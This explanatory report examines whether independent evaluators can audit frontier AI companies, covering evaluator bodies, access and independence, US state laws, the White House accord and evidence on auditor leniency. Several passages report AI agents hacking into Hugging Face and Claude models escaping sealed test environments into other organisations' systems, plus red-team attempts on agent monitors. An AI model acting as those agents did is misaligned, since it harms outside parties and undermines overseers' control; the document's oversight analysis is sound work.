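# Can independent evaluators audit frontier AI companies? Money, expertise and independence

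## What is an audit of a frontier AI company, and who carries one out?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In an audit of one of these companies, an outside body checks what the company claims or does about safety against a stated standard and reports a conclusion that other people can rely on. Similarly, in a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's books and gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the accounting rules, and investors who will never see the books act on that opinion.

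Most outside work on frontier AI so far falls short of an audit in this sense. Those who do it are called evaluators, a wider term for any body outside the company that tests its models or examines its safety practices, whether or not it judges them against a fixed standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinctions. It defines verification as confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and evaluation as measuring or analysing a model or the organisation running it. Under its definition, an audit can involve both, but it must be systematic, rest on evidence, and draw on non-public information.

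### Testing, review, investigation and audit

The simplest of these jobs is to test a model. Evaluators give it tasks and measure what it can do, or watch for behaviour its makers did not intend. METR, a Californian nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR then ran the model on its own suite of software tasks. Such a result covers only one model and one set of tasks, and doesn't show how well the company guards that model against theft or who inside the company may run it unsupervised.

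In a review, the company writes its own account of the dangers its models pose, and an outsider judges whether the evidence supports it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report of this kind in August 2026. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR read the public version, a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration" in Anthropic's AI development. For an earlier review, in 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer with this access can examine the evidence in depth, but the company has already chosen which questions the report answers.

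An investigation starts after something has gone wrong. After OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, documented what the agents had done. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR later investigated cases at Anthropic in which Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems. In such investigations, METR reads transcripts of what the agents did, interviews staff, and studies the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

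An audit needs a standard to check against, and examples of this are harder to find. A fairly close one is the assessment that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, agreed with OpenAI in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces the four claims Apollo will check: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Apollo is to publish its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. Those claims are about models, and an audit of the whole company would cover more. An auditor might check, for instance, whether Anthropic has kept to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.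 Anthropic can change that policy between audits, and has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

People in the field use the word audit loosely. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* sorts audits into five kinds, covering AI systems, training design, deployment, security and governance, so by its definition a test of a single model counts as an audit. When leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, they committed to "independent external auditors" before anyone had settled what those auditors would examine. Brundage and colleagues try to make the term more precise with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out that the company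 has deceived it about anything important. They place the best current practice at level one, propose level two as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

### The bodies that do the work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Donors provide most of its income. METR also lists the UK AI Security Institute among its funders and earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office.

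Two more evaluators now working with the large companies, SecureBio and Transluce, are nonprofits. SecureBio specialises in biological threats and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Transluce is examining the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training, to find what those tests miss. Apollo Research started as a nonprofit in 2023, and its founders wrote that year that any profits from auditing could pay for research. It has tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage.

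Goodfire is a commercial start-up that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Its staff will analyse OpenAI's models during training. Goodfire will publish findings, but the "primary audience" for the work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which makes Goodfire more like a consultant than an auditor. Faculty is also commercial. Accenture, a consulting group of about 799,000 people, acquired it as its specialist AI business. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty to lead its first team of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Commercial assurance firms test, inspect or certify for a fee in other industries. At least one is taking an interest in AI auditing, since an employee of UL Solutions, best known for testing the safety of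 products, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public bodies that test models but do not regulate the companies. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the US Department of Commerce. The two institutes, under their earlier names, ran their first joint test in November 2024, on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. The American institute had access through voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator, and it takes technical advice from METR on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

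### Why outsiders at all?

The company that trained a frontier model knows it better than anyone else. Its staff have the training data, the logs, the unreleased versions and the record of what went wrong. An outside auditor starts with much less information and needs the company's help to get more, so the case for using one has to rest on something other than superior knowledge.

The case for outside auditors rests mostly on incentives. A company that is racing its rivals also decides whether its own product is too dangerous to release, and Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Apollo Research points out that internal auditors may go easy on a project because they don't want their colleagues to see them as the people who slow everything down. Close-knit teams also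 talk themselves out of doubts. A reader who had only the public version of Anthropic's August report could not have found the understatement, whether the reason for it was caution, secrecy or self-interest.

Publishing more would help only up to a point, because some details would assist criminals or competitors and others mean little to anyone without the training to interpret them. An outside expert can read the confidential material on the public's behalf. An expert who works with several companies can also compare them, which no company's own staff can do. Some evidence suggests that outside review improves safety in practice. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American institutes that found problems which developers then fixed before release.

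Some of the people making this argument have a stake in it. Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and all three organizations stand to gain work or influence if auditing spreads. Apollo has acknowledged that outside auditors have perverse incentives of their own. It warned that a clean report can create false confidence or serve as "safety washing", where a company uses the audit to look careful without being so, and that developers can learn to pass the audit instead of making the system safe. Apollo also held that auditors' recommendations need a regulator's authority behind them to improve safety.

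### What METR said about GPT-4 and Claude

METR and its predecessor were among the first outsiders to test frontier models before release, and many people thought they were auditors. But in a post called *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations.

The reasons it gave are a good test of any later claim to have audited an AI company. All the work took place under a non-disclosure agreement, so METR was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally committed to taking the findings into account when deciding whether to release a model. METR also lacked the access that a proper evaluation requires. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4, which means training it further on particular tasks to see what it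 might become capable of. They also never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in its published account of GPT-4 that a reliable judgement would need further experiments on the final model.

Much of this has changed, though unevenly. Evaluators now have far better access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to assess companies instead of single models, and to be repeated at intervals whether or not a company is launching a product. METR's *Updates* list five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and two three-week attempts to defeat the systems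 that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents.

Progress on the right to publish has been less even. Since October 2026, METR has had a team inside Anthropic whose findings the company cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions. Only months earlier, however, the GPT-5.6 Sol test took place under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. METR still calls its work "measurement research and applied assessments", which is the accurate description under the definition at the start of this section.

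### What an effective auditor needs

An auditor needs money and computing power, because it is expensive to hire experienced researchers and to run a large model through thousands of tasks. It needs expertise, including knowledge of how a test can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. It also needs access to whichever of the company's models, training data, logs, documents, internal tools and staff the work requires.

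An auditor also needs three kinds of independence. Financial independence means that neither the auditor's income nor its staff's personal wealth depends on the company. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers signed a letter setting out a minimum, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment contingent on what it finds. Editorial independence means that the auditor decides its own conclusions and when to publish them. Political independence means that officials and parties cannot use the auditor's budget, leadership or access to influence its findings. Political independence matters most obviously for government institutes, but also for private bodies that rely on public grants or contracts.

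Anthropic has a similar list. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic asks for expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. The list doesn't include the evaluator's resources or its protection from governments.

Strength in one of these conditions does not make up for weakness in another, because each governs a different step between a fact inside the company and a reader outside it. Access lets the auditor see the fact. Expertise lets the auditor recognise what it means, and money and computing power allow enough testing to be sure of it. Editorial independence lets the auditor publish the finding. Financial and political independence give the auditor no reason to ignore a problem and give the reader some reason to believe the result. If any step fails, the work done at the others may never reach anyone. METR had the expertise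 to test GPT-4 but lacked the access. It had more access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but a reader of the published summary cannot tell whether the need for OpenAI's approval changed what METR reported.

An audit can fail in the same way if it has too few staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and broad access to internal systems at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that so small a team would spend most of its capacity just keeping up with the documents. Krell was commenting from outside and offered no figures, but the objection is hard to dismiss, because the right to read everything is of little use to a team that only has time to read a fraction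 of it.

The conditions can also conflict. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation, more than any charity is likely to offer. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' letter. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it relies on the companies it examines for part of its computing power, which they provide as large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which they meter the use of their models.

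## Does any law require frontier AI companies to be audited?

Illinois was the first American state to require frontier AI companies to have an outside audit, but the duty does not begin until January 2028. Until then, American companies are acting on a promise they made at the White House on 29 September 2026, when six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

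### The White House accord

Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of checks. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure someone acts on them.

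Banks and listed companies have long organised their checks in much this way, but they do so under legal duties. The accord creates no legal obligation, though President Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it includes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It also doesn't set qualifications for the auditor, a test of independence or a method of testing, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The companies choose their own auditors, and no official has to approve the choice. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

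The accord had no dates until 3 December, when administration officials met the companies and the White House published a timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) notes in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December requirement for auditors by signing a contract.

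The timing is also awkward, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards they would check are due. The auditor's job has become less clear too. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but in the December statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the auditor is "to monitor model safety". A firm might satisfy that wording by testing one model, without examining the company at all.

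The administration may still add to this. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House AI task force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027.

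### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

The Illinois law, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must retain an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later.

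The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one section of the Act. That section requires the company to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The framework must cover ten topics, such as the security of unreleased models and the company's response to serious incidents. But the company writes the framework itself and the Act sets no maximum level of risk, so a company with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it. It could also change the framework between audits, as Anthropic has often changed its own policy, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

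The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards, but frontier AI auditors don't yet. The company may pay the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Illinois General Assembly didn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a firm that also sells the company consulting services, or resells its products, would be disqualified. The auditor must at least disclose in its report any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, and how it managed them.

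The Act is more generous about access, allowing the auditor to see everything "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. The company can still make the auditor read the material on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect real secrets, but they also make it harder for the auditor to check a finding later or defend it against the company's objections.

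The finished report goes to the company. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. However, another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

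A company that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. The same penalties apply to a company that breaks its own framework, and the attorney general could use a critical audit report as evidence that it did. The Act does not list obstructing the auditor as a separate violation, and it sets no deadline for the auditor's report. The first audits may not be published until well into 2028.

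### California, New York and the European Union

Illinois's frontier AI law requires an audit, but the similar laws in California and New York do not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template of definitions, thresholds and duties across the three states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as a duty "with no analog in California or New York law".

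California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A company that used none can comply by saying so. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has similar disclosure requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

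Whether a company must disclose an incident depends heavily on how the law defines one. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the break-in involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting in California, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Illinois uses a similar definition. An auditor there will examine how a company identifies and responds to such incidents, but the audit does not cover the duty to report them to the state, which is in a different section of the Act.

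California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring frontier companies to hire one. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two laws from September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a public registry and bars unregistered people and firms from doing the AI audits it covers. From 2029, registered auditors must meet rules on independence and transparency and keep their records for at least ten years. SB 813 directs a state agency to write rules for "independent verification organizations", which would check AI systems against laws and standards. Connecticut and Virginia have similar schemes. Since several frontier companies are based in California, its rules may determine who can do the audits that Illinois requires.

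The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but the Act does not require a regular outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules under which developers mostly assess and report on themselves.

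The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes further. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, as well as testing the models themselves. They can skip the independent tests if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. These evaluators test models, but nobody has to give an opinion on the company's conduct as a whole.

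| Law or code | Outside audit required? | Independence and competence | Who pays | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No financial interest either way; experience with frontier safety experts | The company; payment cannot depend on results | The company; redacted copy to the public, state agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
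| California SB 53 | No; company discloses its use of outside evaluators | None set | Not applicable | Not applicable | $1 million per violation of its other duties |
| New York RAISE Act | No | None set | Not applicable | Not applicable | $1 million for a first violation of its other duties |
| EU AI Act | No; company must evaluate riskier models, and the Commission may do so | Commission may appoint independent experts | Not specified | Not applicable | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
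| EU Code of Practice | Outside model tests for signatories, with exceptions | Independent and "adequately qualified" | Not specified | EU AI Office, as part of the company's report on the model | None of its own; the AI Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act |

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would replace the state laws with a stricter national system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026. Companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would fall into groups based on their size over the previous three years.

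The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual audit, much like the one in Illinois, for "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development. It repeats the Illinois wording on competence and financial interest almost exactly, but its penalties are much heavier, at up to $1 million per violation per day. Federal officials would write minimum requirements for the companies' frameworks, so a company could no longer set its standard entirely by itself.

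"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new official in the Department of Commerce. The organisation's staff would continuously assess whether the company's precautions were adequate, whereas an Illinois auditor checks only whether the company complied. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would find this hard to judge, because no existing test measures benefits and catastrophes on the same scale. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

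The verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. They could lose their licence if a model they had verified proved inadequately protected, unless they had identified the fault and the company had failed to fix it. This risk would give them a commercial reason to be strict, which the Illinois law does not provide.

The bill has made little progress and in September was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and saw a chance of a floor vote on a combined AI package in December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They will also have to settle a dispute over state powers, since the bill would stop states from imposing their own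 audit rules on frontier developers. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that Pritzker wants federal rules that build on state laws without overriding them. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, told Capitol News Illinois that strong federal regulation would be preferable to 50 different state laws.

### How many companies, and by when?

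Six companies have promised in an accord to hire an "auditor or evaluator" by 31 December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI could meet this promise by naming outside evaluators they already work with.

The Illinois law will probably cover between five and ten companies in January 2028. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX meet the law's revenue test and very probably its computing power test. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon easily meet the revenue test, but would need to have trained a model above the computing power threshold themselves. A few large Chinese developers might also qualify, though Illinois would struggle to enforce an audit in China. The estimate is rough because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use in training, and the law would not cover a company that built a frontier model with computing power below the threshold. A better count should be available in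 2027, when large developers must register with the Illinois emergency management agency, which must publish a list of them.

The FRONTIER Act would not change these numbers much. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, described its target as a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Act's lower revenue threshold could add a few well-funded start-ups. If it passed early in 2027, companies would have a year to retain their first auditors, so the deadline would again fall in early 2028. There might be eight audits a year, a tiny market compared with accountancy, but each audit needs people who understand frontier models, and they are already scarce.

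## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

An AI company chooses and pays its own auditor under both the White House accord and the Illinois law. Most auditing works this way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. This arrangement spares taxpayers the expense, but it gives the auditor a reason to be lenient with the client.

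A company that chooses its own auditor can approach several candidates and hire the one it expects to be most lenient. People in the bond market call this rating shopping, and *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market* (Cohen, 2011) describes investment banks that hire only the agencies offering the most favourable ratings. This biases the results even if every auditor is honest. Honest auditors make errors in both directions, so a company that always hires whoever errs in its favour will get audits that are too lenient on average.

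Once hired, an auditor comes to depend on the income and knows that the company can replace it after an unwelcome report, so it may soften a finding without being asked. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that AI providers may prefer auditors who do "more superficial exercises". NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) quotes the warning.

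### When leniency pays

An example with invented numbers shows how much an auditor could lose by reporting a fault. Suppose an auditor charges an AI company $10 million a year, of which $4 million is profit, and expects to keep the client for another five years, for a total profit of $20 million. This year the auditor finds a serious fault and must decide whether to report it. The company has a 5% chance of replacing the auditor after a favourable report and a 40% chance after an unfavourable one. Reporting the fault therefore raises the chance of losing the client by 35 percentage points, which costs the auditor $7 million on average.

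Hiding the fault has a cost too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it later comes to light and people blame the auditor, who would then lose $30 million in fines, damages and other business. The expected penalty is $3 million, so the auditor does $4 million better by keeping quiet. In general, leniency pays when

(u − f) × V > q × D

where u and f are the chances of losing the client after an unfavourable and a favourable report, V is the client's future value to the auditor, q is the chance of exposure, and D is the damage that exposure would do. With these numbers, honesty becomes the cheaper course only if the chance of exposure rises above 23%.

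Illinois forbids payments that depend on the audit's results, but that rule would not help here, because the auditor in the example earns the same fee this year whatever it finds. Its finding affects only whether it will earn another fee next year.

If an official drew the auditor's name at random each year, the auditor would be equally likely to lose the client whether it reported a fault or hid it. Hiding the fault would bring an expected penalty of $3 million and no gain. A long fixed term would help less. If the company had to keep its auditor for five years, a bad report in the first year might raise the chance of non-renewal by only 10 percentage points, because four more reports would follow before the company decided. Reporting the fault would then cost the auditor an expected $2 million, less than the expected $3 million penalty for hiding it. In the last year the original calculation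 would apply again, unless the law stopped the company from reappointing the same auditor.

An auditor that charges nothing can face the same pressure. A nonprofit may need the company for early use of unreleased models, internal records and free computing time. Its researchers build their work on that access, and some donors may support it because it has access. Suppose the nonprofit would give up $12 million in grants to keep five years of access, and the company is as likely as before to withdraw it after an unfavourable report. Such a report then has an expected cost of $4.2 million, still more than the $3 million expected penalty for a dishonest one. However, a nonprofit has little to offer except its credibility, so it may fear exposure more than a commercial firm does. If exposure would do it $50 million of damage, the expected penalty rises to $5 million, and the honest report again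 has the lower expected cost.

| Arrangement (all numbers invented) | Expected cost of reporting the fault | Expected cost of hiding it | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses each year | 35% × $20m = $7m | 10% × $30m = $3m | Hiding it |
| Random assignment each year | $0 | $3m | Reporting it |
| Five-year term, first year | 10% × $20m = $2m | $3m | Reporting it |
| Five-year term, last year, renewable | 35% × $20m = $7m | $3m | Hiding it |
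| Unpaid nonprofit, access renewed yearly | 35% × $12m = $4.2m | $3m | Hiding it |
| Same nonprofit, with more to lose | 35% × $12m = $4.2m | 10% × $50m = $5m | Reporting it |

Donors can have interests of their own. AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage set up to promote the auditing of frontier AI, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company and current and former employees of frontier AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage said those employees "would love to see more accountability". That may be true, but some of them probably also own shares in the companies. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) consider philanthropy too unpredictable to sustain the field and propose a pooled fund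 that would choose and pay the assessors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether different incentives change what auditors report comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court began requiring annual audits of highly polluting plants. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, the plant hired and paid the auditor.

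That system already had safeguards. Auditors needed technical degrees, the regulator recertified them every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

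In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on the 473 plants that qualified for an audit in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked 233 at random for the new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. Each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a real audit and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as measured by these repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

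The colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of it. In the repeat readings, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes.

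Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. They still made some plants look cleaner than they were, since 39% of their particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants the researchers assigned to it than at plants that hired it. So the improvement cannot have come only from attracting more honest firms.

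About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

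The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern, because only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. When inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the regulator threatened the plant with closure or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, and there were too few plants to try each part alone. They argue that the parts depend on one another anyway, since central payment does little if a plant can still shop for a lenient auditor, as does random assignment if the plant can bribe the assigned auditor and nobody checks the readings.

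The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because the bonus came a year later. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the comparison is over time and not between randomly assigned groups, so another change in the same season could explain the jump. Weaker evidence suggests that the repeat readings mattered by themselves. Audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old system after the colleges had unexpectedly rechecked one of their clients there.

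In January 2015, Gujarat added random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecking to its official audit scheme. 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the study, attributes this partly to the regulator's involvement from the start and to wide agreement that the old system had failed. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that assign auditors to projects at random. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and another clause still refers to audits that the company assigns. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could damage the auditors' credibility.

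### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

Gujarat's auditors were small firms selling a cheap service, so large professional firms might behave better. Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) are a good test of this. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and investors around the world rely on their ratings.

Investors used to pay for bond ratings. Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared how the two agencies rated the same corporate bonds. Before 1974, Moody's gave the higher ratings. After S&P began charging issuers, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

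The average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category, but that was enough to lower the interest on a bond by around 0.1 percentage points and save the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P raised its ratings only where it or the issuer had more to gain, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or weaker credit. Some of the higher ratings may have been better informed rather than favours, because a company that pays its rating agency may also tell it more. An auditor chosen by an AI company may likewise find it easier to get candid answers.

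More recent evidence is harder to explain in this way. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) studied loans whose interest rate rises automatically when an agency lowers the borrower's rating. The cost of a downgrade varies widely between loans and between steps on the rating scale. Under a loan that Walt Disney took out in 2005, a fall from A+ to A cost nothing, but a fall to A− could cost up to $225,000 a year. A downgrade was about 26% less likely when its cost to the client was one standard deviation higher, though this cost should make no difference if agencies looked only at the borrower's finances. The agencies were most reluctant to downgrade clients who could bring them the most profit.

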